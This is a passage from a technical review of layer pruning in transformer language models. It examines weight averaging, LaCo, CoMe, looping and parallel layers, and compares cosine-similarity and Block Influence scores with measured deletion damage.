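Garcia calls this baseline "LaCo-style", but LaCo merges layers by a different rule. Applied to layers 4 and 5, that rule returns layer 5 unchanged and so deletes layer 4, which raised perplexity by 5.6% in Garcia's tests. LaCo would also have checked the final hidden state before accepting the merge. The 677% is therefore evidence against plain averaging, not against LaCo. Garcia suggests that LaCo's better published results come from larger and more redundant models, but the difference between the rules alone makes the comparison uninformative.

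Averaging also does worse than deletion in a larger model. Wang and colleagues shortened Llama 2 7B to 23 layers by deletion, then merged layers 19 and 20 in various proportions. Every mixture had a higher perplexity than keeping layer 20, even when they mixed only the attention weights or only the MLP weights and took the rest from layer 20. This test is more informative than most comparisons of merging and deletion because it uses the same two layers throughout.

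### The same function with different weights

Averaging can fail even when two layers compute exactly the same function. Leaving out bias terms, a simple MLP is a sum over its hidden units:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_j v_j\,\phi(u_j \cdot x)$$

Here $u_j$ holds the weights into unit $j$, $v_j$ holds the weights out of it, and $\phi$ is the nonlinear function. The MLP's output is a sum over its units, so their order doesn't matter as long as each unit keeps its own $u_j$ and $v_j$. An MLP in Llama 2 7B has 11,008 hidden units, and nothing in training puts matching units from two layers in the same position.

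In this example, layers A and B have two hidden units each. Both layers map input feature $a$ to output direction $p$ and feature $b$ to output direction $q$, but layer B has its units in the reverse order. The function $\phi$ here leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output for a = 1, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | a → p | b → q | p |
| Layer B | b → q | a → p | p |
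| Average | ½a + ½b → ½p + ½q | ½a + ½b → ½p + ½q | ½p + ½q |

In the averaged layer, each unit has an activation of ½ and adds ¼p + ¼q, so the two together add ½p + ½q instead of p. The output is the same for $a = 0$, $b = 1$, so the layer can no longer distinguish $a$ from $b$.

Without the nonlinearity, the cause is visible in the algebra. If $U$ holds a layer's incoming weights and $V$ its outgoing weights, averaging both matrices gives

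$$\tfrac{1}{4}(V_A U_A + V_B U_B + V_A U_B + V_B U_A)$$

The first two products are the original functions. The last two connect the input side of one layer to the output side of the other, which makes sense only if the two layers' units match.

Wang and colleagues attribute the failure of averaging to the MLPs. They argue that attention weights are aligned across layers because the residual stream gives all layers common coordinates. But in their test, merging attention alone also did worse than deletion. The residual stream fixes the coordinates at a layer's input and output, but not those inside the layer.

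Maurya, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment*, show how much freedom attention has. They study the merging of separately fine-tuned models, but the same algebra applies to two layers of one model. The attention scores depend on the query matrix $W_Q$ and the key matrix $W_K$ only through the product $W_Q W_K^\top$. For any invertible matrix $R$, the matrices $W_Q R$ and $W_K R^{-\top}$ have the same product and so give the same scores. If one layer uses the first pair of matrices and another uses the second, averaging them by position gives the product

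$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,W_Q (I + R)(I + R^{-1})\,W_K^\top$$

If $R$ multiplies everything by $c$, one layer's queries are $c$ times the other's and its keys are $1/c$ times the other's. Averaging then multiplies every score by $(1+c)(1+1/c)/4$, which is about 1.6 for $c = 4$ and 3.0 for $c = 10$. If $R$ reverses every sign, the averaged query and key matrices are both zero. All scores are therefore equal, and the head spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it can attend to, even though both original heads had the same, possibly very selective, pattern. Rotary position encoding, which Llama and Pythia use, restricts $R$ but still allows both cases.

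The value and output matrices can also change without affecting the layer's output, as long as their product stays the same. The order of a layer's attention heads is arbitrary too.

### Interpreting a failed merge

A failed merge shows that the weights of two layers are incompatible under the rule used to combine them. It is not evidence that the layers compute different functions or use different representations. Layers A and B compute the same function, take the same features from the residual stream, and add the same directions to it. Averaging their outputs instead of their weights would give exactly p.

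Garcia concludes that layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2 Medium compute nearly the same function with different weights. This is possible, but the evidence is weak. If the two functions were the same, replacing layer 5 with a copy of layer 4 should barely change perplexity. It raised perplexity by 6.6%, more than removing layer 5 did. The low KL divergence in the replacement test may only mean that both layers make small updates, so removing either one has little effect.

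One way to find out is to match the hidden units before averaging. An experimenter would look for the reordering of one layer's units that brings their incoming and outgoing weights closest to the other layer's. In the example above, this would swap layer B's units and make the average exactly right. If averaging layers 4 and 5 still failed after a good match, a difference in function would become the more likely explanation. Neither Garcia's test nor the averaging test by Wang and colleagues included this step.

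Reordering cannot fix the mismatch between query and key matrices. Maurya and colleagues avoid it by merging the product $W_Q W_K^\top$ and splitting the result into a query and a key matrix afterwards. The merged product may need a wider head than either original, in which case the experimenter must widen the head or discard part of the product. Their method still merges the MLP matrices one at a time. That is reasonable for models fine-tuned from the same starting point, whose hidden units should still largely correspond, but two layers of one model start training from separate random weights, so their hidden units may not correspond.

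Averaging would not compress a model well even if the layers were perfectly aligned. Merging two identical layers would produce a single copy, which makes only about half of the pair's combined update. For small updates, doubling the merged layer's update would largely fix this. In the example where each layer adds a tenth of its input, the result would be 1.20 times the input, compared with 1.21 for the intact pair. Neither averaging nor LaCo's rule includes this correction.

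### LaCo compared with deletion

LaCo also requires aligned units, because it adds differences between weights at the same position. Suppose the base layer is A and the next two layers both have B's order. LaCo's rule then gives $2B - A$. For $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, unit 1 has an input of −1 and stays off. Unit 2 has an activation of 2 and output weights $2p - q$, so the merged layer adds $4p - 2q$. Each of the three original layers computes the same function and would add $p$.

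LaCo's results are much better than this example suggests. The table gives the scores Yang and colleagues report for the models before any retraining. The average covers 14 scores on English and Chinese tests. Guessing on MMLU would give a score of 25.

| Model | Layers | Average score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 → 23 | 46.6 → 37.5 | 45.9 → 26.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 → 30 | 55.5 → 47.6 | 55.6 → 45.9 |
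| Baichuan2-7B | 32 → 23 | 56.5 → 41.8 | 54.3 → 31.5 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 40 → 30 | 60.7 → 53.9 | 58.8 → 51.4 |

The 13-billion-parameter models kept most of their MMLU scores after losing a quarter of their layers. Yang and colleagues report that Llama 2 7B kept about 80% of its performance on average, but its MMLU score was barely above guessing, and its perplexity on a set of Wikipedia text rose from 4.46 to 13.93.

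The similarity test is not the main reason the merged models work. Yang and colleagues also merged three fixed groups of four layers in Llama 2 7B without testing each merge. That model scored 53.2 on HellaSwag, compared with 55.7 for the full method. If neighbouring layers have unrelated weights, it is hard to explain why a formula that subtracts the base layer twice works so well.

The main results compare merging with methods that remove parts of every layer and keep the full depth, so they do not show whether merging helps. A separate test at equal compression seems to favour merging, with a HellaSwag score of 55.7 against 48.6 for dropping layers one at a time. Yang and colleagues do not say whether the two versions lost the same layers, so the choice of layers could explain the gap.

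Another of their experiments, which varied the number of layers in each merge from two to six, casts more doubt on the advantage. Under their published formula, merging two layers is the same as deleting one of them. Two-layer merges scored 55.0 on HellaSwag, and merges of three to six layers scored between 55.3 and 55.8. If the experiment followed that formula, adding differences gained less than one point over deletion.

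Wang and colleagues tested the merge step more directly by comparing merging with deletion. They used four merging methods to remove 30% of the parameters of Llama 2 7B, about ten of its 32 layers. They then repeated each run, deleting layers instead of merging them and keeping the layer that the method treats as most important (for LaCo, the shallowest). Two of the methods, MKA and FuseGPT, form weighted sums of layers. Accuracy is averaged over seven multiple-choice tests (62.1 for the intact model), and perplexity is measured on WikiText-2 (5.5 for the intact model).

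| Method | Accuracy, merged | Accuracy, deletion only | Perplexity, merged | Perplexity, deletion only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MKA | 46.4 | 46.2 | 455.3 | 454.7 |
| LaCo | 44.7 | 45.1 | 42.7 | 21.2 |
| FuseGPT | 45.9 | 45.2 | 14.3 | 14.9 |
| CoMe | 48.2 | 46.1 | 16.5 | 21.3 |

Deleting layers instead of merging them halved LaCo's perplexity and slightly raised its accuracy. For MKA and FuseGPT, merging made almost no difference compared with deletion. None of these results supports the idea that a weighted sum of layers preserves much of what the separate layers did. MKA's results also show how little multiple-choice accuracy can reveal, since its accuracy was the second highest in the table but its perplexity was more than 80 times the intact model's.

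The evidence for sliding-window merging also does not isolate the effect of merging. With seven of Llama 2 7B's 32 layers removed, Ding and colleagues report an average of 61.9 on seven tests, compared with 58.4 for the better of two deletion methods. With twelve removed, the deletion method was slightly ahead, at 52.3 against 51.9. The deletion methods used their own criteria to select layers, and the full merging procedure ends with fine-tuning, so either difference could have affected the scores.

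### Whether concatenation avoids the problem

In Wang and colleagues' comparison, merging clearly helped only in CoMe, where it added about two points of accuracy and lowered perplexity by almost five. CoMe never averages two units, so it can avoid the ordering problem in an MLP if each selected unit keeps its own incoming and outgoing weights.

In the two-unit example, suppose that $a$ is much more common than $b$ in the text used for scoring, and that each layer supplies one unit. CoMe would take the a → p unit from both layers. When $a = 1$, the merged layer would add 2p, the same total as the two original layers if the first does not change the second's input. It would add nothing when $b = 1$. Concatenation can therefore preserve the most-used part of both updates at full strength, but it loses the rest, including anything that matters only for rare inputs.

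The method depends on good estimates of which channels matter. Wang and colleagues used 256 text samples for these estimates. With fewer than eight samples, merging did worse than deletion. Merging more than two layers at once lowered accuracy by over three points.

CoMe also badly damages models at this level of compression. Llama 2 7B scored 25.5 on MMLU, no better than guessing, while with LLM-Streamline, another pruning method, it scored 41.8 before any retraining. For Qwen3-4B, average accuracy fell from 66.4 to 42.4 and WikiText-2 perplexity rose from 7.9 to 37.1.

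Choosing the right layers to remove can matter as much as merging them. FuseGPT's deletion-only version of Llama 2 7B had lower perplexity than CoMe's merged model on WikiText-2 (14.9 against 16.5) and on C4, a set of web text (17.6 against 19.9). However, its accuracy was three points lower.

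## Repeating, reordering and running layers in parallel

Merging the weights of different layers rarely works well, but all layers add their outputs to the same residual stream. An experimenter can therefore keep each layer's weights and change only its input, by running the layers in a different order, in parallel, or more than once. Deleting a layer removes its update and also gives later layers unfamiliar input, and these tests help separate the two effects.

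Sun and colleagues ran the broadest set of such tests, on Llama 2 7B and BERT-Large. BERT-Large is an older model with 24 layers and 340 million parameters that reads a whole text at once instead of generating it. In every variant, the researchers ran the first and last layers as usual and changed only a block in the middle, which they widened step by step.

| Variant | What happens in the middle block |
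|---|---|
| Middle repeat | Every position runs the weights of the centre layer (16 in Llama, 12 in BERT) |
| Reverse | The layers run from last to first |
| Random order | The layers run in a shuffled order, with scores averaged over ten seeds |
| Parallel | All layers receive the same input, and the average of their outputs goes on |
| Looped parallel | The average goes back into the same group, for three passes in total |

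For Llama, each benchmark was rescaled so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant the intact model, and the scores were then combined by taking the median. Middle repeat was by far the most harmful variant and soon reduced the model to guessing. The others, from most to least harmful, were skipping the block, parallel, reverse order, random order and looped parallel. Their scores declined gradually on most benchmarks, though the parallel variant failed on GSM8K, where it made arithmetic errors.

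BERT had the same best and worst variants, but its scores are weaker evidence because the standard evaluation fine-tunes the model after the change. In a second version of the evaluation, the researchers froze BERT and trained only a new output layer. The looped parallel variant sometimes beat the unmodified model in both versions.

Mistral 7B behaved much like Llama, but reordering the layers did particular damage to Pythia-6.9B, so not all trained transformers tolerate reordering as well as Llama does.

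Sun and colleagues suggest that random order does better than reverse order because it keeps, on average, half of all pairs of layers in their original order, while reversal keeps none. This explanation doesn't fit the tabular models in *When Does Depth Help?* (2026), whose accuracy across 60 datasets fell from 0.806 to 0.682 with reversed layers and to 0.650 with shuffled ones.

### Why repeating is worse than skipping

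Running a trained layer ten times does more harm than running nothing. Sun and colleagues' explanation is that each repetition pushes the hidden state further from the states that later layers received in training. As a simplified example of how this can happen, suppose that each of ten layers adds a vector of length 0.1 to the hidden state, whatever the input, and that these vectors are perpendicular to one another.

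| Change to the ten layers | What they add | Distance from the intact state |
|---|---|---|
| Any new order | 0.1 in each direction | 0 |
| Looped parallel, three passes | 0.03 in each direction | 0.22 |
| Parallel, averaged | 0.01 in each direction | 0.28 |
| Skip all ten | Nothing | 0.32 |
| Repeat one layer ten times | 1.0 in a single direction | 0.95 |

Running one layer ten times in place of ten different layers produces three times the error of skipping all ten, because skipping omits ten small updates, while repeating omits nine and adds the other at ten times its proper size.

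Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, tested whether smaller steps prevent this overshoot. They ran a block of middle layers $K$ times in frozen models, with the rest of the network unchanged. If $g(x)$ is the block's output for input $x$, simple repetition feeds each output back in at full strength. Their damped version takes only a fraction of each step:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \frac{1}{K}\big(g(x_k) - x_k\big)$$

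The $K$ small steps add up to roughly one normal update. With six repetitions, simple looping lowered the average score on 16 tasks by 17.7 points, to 37.9%. A version of the damped method that also mixes in the block's normal output stayed stable up to 24 repetitions. This is good evidence that much of the damage comes from the size of the total update rather than from reusing the weights. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) also reports that uncontrolled looping degrades models and changes the scale of the hidden state.

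Chen and colleagues go further and argue that small steps improve on the original computation. They treat a layer as one coarse step along a smooth curve, which several finer steps should follow more accurately. But the later layers were trained on the output of the coarse step, so following the curve more accurately may not give them better input. In the researchers' own toy network, the error was 0.015 without looping, 0.36 with two damped steps and 2.88 with two full ones. Gains in real models were small. The largest was 2.6 points, on a multiple-choice test, and 40% of the model and benchmark combinations showed either a loss or no clear gain.

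A single extra pass can be harmless, even at full strength. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B with each possible block of layers repeated once. Accuracy on part of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, rose when layers 18–22 ran twice, but collapsed when the repeated block included layers from both sides of layer 6. Layers 18–22 were the best of many blocks tested on one benchmark, so some of the gain may be luck. In *There Is No Free Loop* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026), a loop that raised the same model's layer passes from 36 to 45 did not significantly improve accuracy on GSM8K (89.4% to 91.4%) or on a harder mathematics test (76.0% to 76.6%).

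Results look much stronger when the arrangement is chosen separately for each question. *Skip a Layer or Loop it?* (2025) reports that for more than 60% of the questions a model got wrong, some combination of skipped, repeated and restacked layers gives the right answer. But a search that checks many arrangements against the correct answer will sometimes succeed by luck, as the idealised controller for OPT-1.3B did. Westerhoff and colleagues rebuilt a later system of this kind and trained a router to pick an arrangement without access to the answer. In their main setup, the router's first choice was the ordinary layer order in all six models.

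### Averaging outputs instead of weights

Running $M$ layers in parallel and averaging their outputs gives

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(x + g_i(x)\big) = x + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} g_i(x)$$

The shared input $x$ is not scaled down, and each layer's update keeps its direction. Averaging the layers' weights does not guarantee this, because the hidden units of two layers may not match.

But averaging the outputs of $M$ parallel layers also shrinks each layer's update to $1/M$ of its size. With ten layers, each update loses 90% of its size, which may explain why this variant did only somewhat better than skipping.

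Sun and colleagues suggest that looping helps because some layers contribute only after others have prepared the input, and another pass would give those layers a second chance. The shrinkage offers a simpler explanation, because $K$ passes bring the total update to about $K/M$ of its full size. On that explanation, the best number of passes should grow in proportion to $M$, and the researchers found that it did, except when nearly all the layers ran in parallel. When the "group" was a single layer, three passes did worse than one, as the same explanation predicts.

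The size of the update cannot be the whole explanation, though. Three passes through ten layers supply only about 30% of the combined update, yet looped parallel did better than random order, which applies every update in full. Either it helps for the layers to receive each other's output, or small updates are safer when the input is unfamiliar. Running the group once and multiplying the averaged update by three would help separate these explanations, because the total update would be similar but no layer in the group would receive another's output.

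Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, avoid the shrinkage by adding the layers' updates instead of averaging their outputs. For two neighbouring layers, this gives $x + g_1(x) + g_2(x)$. The only difference from the intact pair is that the second layer's input no longer includes $g_1(x)$, so the method directly tests how much the second layer depends on the first.

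In Llama 2 7B, running layers 17 to 27 in parallel raised perplexity on web text from 6.2 to 9.3. Calvo González and colleagues measured a similar perplexity, 9.1, after shuffling layers 15 to 25. Merging the weights of neighbouring layers gave almost the same results as deleting them, and neither worked for more than a few layers.

Running layers 4 to 29 in pairs also gave a perplexity of 9.1, even though it affected more than twice as many layers. It cut the number of sequential steps from 32 to 19. Each layer misses at most one neighbour's update and still receives the combined result of all earlier pairs. Groups of three did worse.

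Perplexity does not capture all of the loss in performance. With 14 layers running in pairs, in a slightly modified version built for speed, the model scored 45.3 on MMLU, compared with 45.8 for the original. With 18 layers in pairs, it scored 35.2 on MMLU, while its HellaSwag score fell only from 78.2 to 73.7.

### Shared space, different functions

Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers share a representation space but perform different functions. The evidence for a shared space comes mainly from reordering. Running the layers in the wrong order worked clearly better than skipping them, so their updates remained useful even when their inputs were unfamiliar.

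That result is stronger evidence that the layers share output coordinates than that they process their inputs in a common way. In the example with ten layers, each layer's update is the same for every input, so reordering the layers does no harm. Real layers do respond to their input, but part of each update may be a constant shift that helps wherever the layer runs. A fair control would replace every middle layer's update with its average over many texts. If the reordered model did better than this control, its layers would have to be extracting something useful from their new inputs.

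Performance collapses when copies of the centre layer replace the middle layers, so the middle layers can't all compute the same function. The collapse doesn't measure how different their functions are, because even a modest difference can grow when the model applies the same layer many times. Some neighbouring layers may still closely resemble each other. In GPT-2 Medium, using one layer's weights in two neighbouring positions raised perplexity by only about 6%.

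### Replacement against interchange

Garcia turns the question of whether two layers are equivalent into two measurements. Let $p$ be the original model's next-token probabilities, $p_{i \leftarrow j}$ the probabilities after layer $j$'s weights overwrite layer $i$'s, and $p_{i \leftrightarrow j}$ those after the two layers trade places. Averaging over a set of prompts $x$ gives

$$d_{\text{repl}}(i,j) = \max\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{i \leftarrow j}),\;\; \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{j \leftarrow i})\Big)$$

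$$d_{\text{int}}(i,j) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{i \leftrightarrow j})$$

Replacement has two directions, and Garcia keeps the worse score. Garcia calls this choice conservative, but it widens the gap between the two measures. Using the mean instead would lower the average replacement score of adjacent pairs in Qwen3-8B from 1.13 to 0.75 but would hardly change the ranking.

Interchange and replacement scores can differ sharply for the same layers. For layers 25 and 26 of Qwen3-8B, the interchange score is 0.056 and the replacement score is 0.334. The model's predictions depend little on which of the two runs first, but neither layer is a good substitute for the other. The gap is largest for adjacent layers, where interchange scores average less than half of replacement scores, and it nearly disappears for layers three apart. Order therefore matters least between neighbours,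 which fits the success of running layers in pairs.

Garcia gives each layer its lowest score with any partner, then removes the lowest-scoring layers. The table shows the results with three layers removed.

| Model | Test used to choose | Layers removed | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Replacement | 28, 31, 32 | 48.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Interchange, within one region | 15, 17, 20 | 10.2% |
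| Qwen3-8B | Interchange, spread out | 17, 21, 26 | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Random draw | 10, 20, 25 | 17.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Replacement | 9, 10, 11 | 39.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Interchange | 24, 25, 26 | 40.3% |

Replacement clearly produced a bad set in Qwen3-8B, since the 95% interval for that set's perplexity does not overlap the interval for the best interchange set. There is much less evidence that interchange produced a good one. The random set's perplexity of 14.20 lies inside the interchange set's interval, 12.04 to 14.89, and the spread-out interchange set was only slightly better than the random set.

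In Llama 3.1 8B, interchange scores were again lower, averaging 30% of the replacement score for the same pair. The two tests selected entirely different layers, but removing either set did about the same damage. A large gap between the scores therefore does not imply a large difference in damage from removal. Garcia attributes this to replacement scores in Llama already being low for most pairs, so both tests lead to layers that are fairly safe to remove.

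Neither score directly measures the effect of removing a layer. Two layers could each add something essential and still work in either order, in which case the interchange score would wrongly mark them as safe to remove. Across all the layers of Qwen3-8B, the replacement score had a stronger rank correlation with the damage from removing a single layer (0.78, compared with 0.57 for interchange), but it was worse at finding the few layers whose removal did the least damage.

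### How the gap changes in training

Garcia used checkpoints that the Pythia project published from throughout training to measure when the gap appears. For adjacent layers in Pythia-410M, the average replacement score minus the interchange score rose from 0.035 before training to 0.263 at the end. In Pythia-1.4B it rose from 0.034 to 0.403, though not steadily.

A few adjacent pairs, in which replacement does far more damage than interchange, account for much of the larger model's gap between the two scores. Its median gap is 0.067, lower than the 0.148 in Pythia-410M, but its largest is 2.36. A small gap does not make two layers equivalent, since only three of the 66 pairs that Garcia tested in this model had a replacement score below 0.10.

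Garcia takes the growing gap between the two scores as a sign that training makes layers more specialised. That is plausible, but an untrained model's predictions are close to uniform whichever layers are changed, so both scores, and therefore the gap, have to start near zero. A ratio would avoid this problem, and ratios from models that Garcia trained from scratch suggest that layers become less specialised. In a 24-layer model with rotary position encoding, the interchange score rose from 46% of the replacement score after 5,000 steps to 68% after 30,000. That model had only 101 million parameters, so the same may not be true of Pythia, but the result shows that the absolute gap alone is weak evidence of specialisation.

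### Four meanings of "redundant"

What it means to call layers redundant depends on the test. Deleting a layer tests whether the rest of the model can do without its update. Replacing it with another layer tests whether that layer's function can substitute for the original. Swapping two layers tests whether their order matters, and averaging their weights tests whether weights at the same position in each layer do the same job.

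The table uses some simple pairs of layers to show how the answers can differ. Averaging here means running the averaged weights in both positions, so that losing a layer does not affect the result.

| Pair of layers | Delete one | Replace one | Interchange | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical weights, with a large update that both positions need | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Same function and same large update, but hidden units in a different order | Fails | Passes | Passes | Usually fails |
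| Two different large updates, neither dependent on the other | Fails | Fails | Passes | Usually fails |
| One layer adds almost nothing, the other a lot | Passes for the first layer | Fails | Passes | Usually fails |

The first pair has redundant weights, so the model could store one set instead of two, but it still has to run both layers. The third pair has no redundant weights or computation, though the two layers could run at the same time. An engineer can remove a layer outright only from the last pair.

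The same distinctions apply to the middle layers of Llama 2 7B. Removing a few of them lowers performance moderately, and many can run out of order, but the model fails when copies of one middle layer replace the others. An engineer who wants a smaller model should therefore test deletion, and one who wants to share weights between positions should test replacement. Even interchanging layers is only a rough guide to whether they can run in parallel, because cross terms that cancel in a swap do not cancel when the layers run in parallel.

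## How hidden states change when layers are skipped

Experimenters can study how an altered model has changed internally by measuring the direction, length and variance of its hidden states. Perplexity and benchmark scores show only how much its output worsens. The variance of a hidden state is the spread of its entries around their mean. If the mean is zero, the variance is the squared length divided by the number of entries, so it carries much the same information as length.

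To measure a change in a hidden state's direction, researchers compare it with another state. Glavas and colleagues compared each state under uniform and random skipping with the full model's state at the same depth. Other studies compare states at different depths of a single model, which gives a matrix with one cosine similarity for every pair of layers.

### Groups of similar layers

Sun and colleagues computed matrices of the similarity between layers' hidden states in Llama 2 and averaged them over their benchmarks. In the 13-billion-parameter model, which has 40 layers numbered from zero, layer 0 forms its own group, layers 1 to 3 resemble each other, the middle layers form one long group, and the last one or two layers differ from the rest. The 7-billion-parameter model has two layers in its beginning group and two in its ending group. Even distant layers within the middle group have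 similar states. For example, the fourth layer's states closely resemble those of the fourth layer from the top.

Sun and colleagues repeated the measurement on Pythia models of 14 million to 12 billion parameters, using 100 passages from LAMBADA. Even the 70-million-parameter model had clear boundaries between a beginning, a middle and an ending group of layers, and the ending group was a single layer at every size. They write that the beginning group's share of the layers shrinks as models grow, but also that the group's size grows in proportion to depth. These statements conflict, but under either one, most of a larger model's extra layers are in the middle group.

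Sun and colleagues suggest that the three groups are three representation spaces. They accept that high cosine similarity only hints at a shared space, and they give more weight to the fact that the layers that stand out in the similarity matrix are also the ones that are hard to remove from Llama 2 7B without harming its performance. This match could have a simpler cause. A layer that greatly changes the direction of the hidden state will stand out in the matrix, and removing it will probably harm performance, whether or not it shares a representation space with its neighbours.

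### Skipping compared with repeating

The same matrices help explain why running the centre layer's weights in every middle position does more harm than skipping those positions. Sun and colleagues compared the two changes in Llama 2 7B, with the altered block starting at layer 13. The skipping version, which left out five layers and ran the other 27, had a matrix with the same pattern as the intact model's. In the repeating version, the states drifted apart as the centre layer repeated, and their variance rose sharply in the last two layers.

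The drift fits the overshoot that comes from adding one layer's update many times. The surge is more informative. Llama normalises the state before each step, so the size of a layer's update depends almost entirely on its input's direction rather than its length. The last two layers still had their original weights, so if they suddenly added much larger updates, the drifted states probably pointed in directions those layers rarely or never received in training.

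This result covers one block in one model, and the matrix compares the altered model's states only with each other. If skipping had rotated every state by the same amount, the matrix would look normal, but the last layers could no longer use the states. The benchmark scores provide the evidence that the last layers can still use them.

### What cosine similarity leaves out

A state with three numbers is enough to show the main problems. Suppose a later layer outputs "yes" if the second number is above 0.5 and "no" otherwise. This example ignores normalisation.

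| What the layer does | State before | State after | Cosine similarity | Answer before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the deciding feature | (10, 0, 0) | (10, 1, 0) | 0.995 | No → yes |
| Writes something that no later layer uses | (10, 1, 0) | (10, 1, 5) | 0.895 | Yes → yes |
| Doubles the state | (10, 1, 0) | (20, 2, 0) | 1.000 | Yes → yes |
| Removes the deciding feature beside a very large entry | (100, 1, 0) | (100, 0, 1) | 0.9999 | Yes → no |

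The layer in the first row determines the answer even though it turns the hidden state by less than 6 degrees, while the layer in the second row turns it by 26 degrees and has no effect on the answer. Scoring layers by one minus the cosine similarity between the states before and after them would give the second layer a score about 20 times higher.

Hinostroza and colleagues combine these two cases to prove that the lowest-scoring layer can be essential. Their proof requires that later layers amplify this layer's change and that the other layers make larger changes in directions that don't affect the answer. Layer 16 of OLMo, an open 32-layer model, comes fairly close to this in practice. It looks unimportant by its cosine score, but removing it lowers accuracy by an average of 66% across ten datasets and reduces it to chance level on ARC-Challenge, a set of science exam questions.

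In the last row of the table, the entry of 100 accounts for nearly all of both vectors' length, so the cosine similarity is 0.9999 even though the remaining entries are at right angles. Hidden states in trained language models often have a few entries far larger than the rest, so high similarity between two layers may mean only that those few entries stayed the same. An experimenter can check this by recomputing the similarity without the largest entries or after subtracting the average state. CKA already subtracts the average, but a large entry that varies between inputs would still dominate it.

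An unusual choice of tokens can cause the same kind of distortion. Song, Oh and colleagues (2024) report in *SLEB* that neighbouring layers of OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B have consistently similar outputs, but they measured this on a single random token, which was also the first token of the text. Among the tokens that Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues checked in Pythia-410M, those whose states stopped changing in the middle layers were first tokens of documents. Similarities measured on a first token alone may therefore be a poor guide to how layers behave on ordinary text.

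CKA also cannot detect rotation, but cosine similarity can. If a layer rotates the states of two inputs from (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (0, 1) and (−1, 0), CKA is still 1, but the cosine similarity between each input's old and new state is 0.

### The missing length

Cosine similarity also ignores the length of the states, which matters a great deal when layers are removed. In *Prune&Comp*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how much the state grows across each layer of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. For each entry of the hidden state, they divided its total absolute value after a layer by its total before the layer. They averaged these ratios over all entries so that a few huge entries could not dominate the result. Every layer made the state larger, and the biggest increase, more than 70%, came in the early layers.

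Deleting a layer therefore leaves the next layer with a hidden state that is too short. That layer normalises its input, so its update is still the usual size, but adding this update to a shorter state turns the state too far. For example, a perpendicular update of length 2 turns a state of length 10 by about 11 degrees and a state of length 7 by about 16 degrees.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues correct the length with a single number for each deleted layer. If $\alpha$ is the average growth that layer $l$ used to produce, the next layer's output becomes

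$$\alpha h_l + g_{l+1}(\alpha h_l)$$

Because of the normalisation, $g_{l+1}$ gives essentially the same update for $\alpha h_l$ as for $h_l$, so the correction changes only the balance between the stream and what later layers add to it. The correction needs no training because the researchers can multiply the embeddings and the output weights of all earlier layers by $\alpha$ in advance.

One test removed the seven layers with the lowest Block Influence (BI) from Llama 3 8B. Average perplexity on three sets of text rose from 8.54 to 58.43, and rescaling the hidden states lowered it to 37.39. The same layers were missing with and without rescaling, so the hidden states' wrong length accounts for roughly two fifths of the increase. Choosing the layers one at a time and recomputing BI after each deletion gave a perplexity of 38.37 without rescaling and 27.16 with it.

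Some of the method's larger improvements do not isolate the effect of length. When five layers were removed using a gradient-based score, perplexity fell from 512.78 to 16.34, but the improved version also reselected the layers after each deletion. Most of that gain could come from avoiding a very bad set of layers to remove.

### Block Influence and its preference for late layers

*ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Block Influence (BI), a score for choosing which layers to delete. A layer's BI is one minus the average cosine similarity between its input and output. The method runs the model on passages from books, computes BI for every layer, and deletes the layers with the lowest scores. The method scores each layer separately, but in all four models tested, the nine or ten lowest-scoring layers were consecutive late layers. In Llama 2 7B, they were layers 21 to 29.

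Part of the reason is the growing length of the stream. If the state has length $\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ perpendicular updates of length 1, the cosine similarity between it and the next state is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{n+1}}$$

The layer that follows one update has a BI of 0.29, the layer that follows ten has 0.047, and the layer that follows thirty has 0.016. BI falls by a factor of about 18 even though every layer adds the same amount. Men and colleagues derive a similar bound for models with random weights, and they find that similarity also rises with depth in trained models.

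This preference is partly reasonable, because an update that is small relative to the stream may also matter less. By the argument above, the last layer should be among the easiest to remove, but deleting it from Llama 2 7B raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37. Deleting only its attention step raised perplexity to 7.65, while deleting only its MLP raised it to 12.35. Men and colleagues suggest that the final MLP is part of the model's token classifier, along with the output matrix.

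How well BI works depends heavily on the test. Removing nine layers by BI from a lower-precision version of Llama 2 7B left the MMLU score almost unchanged (43.17 before, 43.35 after) but raised perplexity from 8.03 to 40.78.

### Similarity against measured damage

An alternative is to measure the effect of deleting each layer. SLEB, a method from Song and colleagues, measures perplexity on a sample text with each layer left out in turn, then deletes the layer whose absence gives the lowest perplexity. It repeats this with the remaining layers until the model is small enough.

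Song and colleagues compared this with selecting layers by cosine similarity on OPT-6.7B and OPT-13B, and cosine similarity raised perplexity much more. Scoring every layer only once, on the intact model, gave an increase between the two. For OPT-6.7B, scoring once picked layers 3 to 8 and layer 10. Each was harmless to remove alone, but removing them all left a gap of six consecutive layers. Repeated scoring picked layers 6, 7, 3, 24, 18, 30 and 11, in that order.

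In Garcia's test on Llama 3.1 8B, removing the three layers with the lowest BI (2, 3 and 5) raised perplexity by 489.5%, while removing the three chosen by SLEB (10, 11 and 25) raised it by 28.3%. Even removing three random layers did far less damage than removing the three with the lowest BI.

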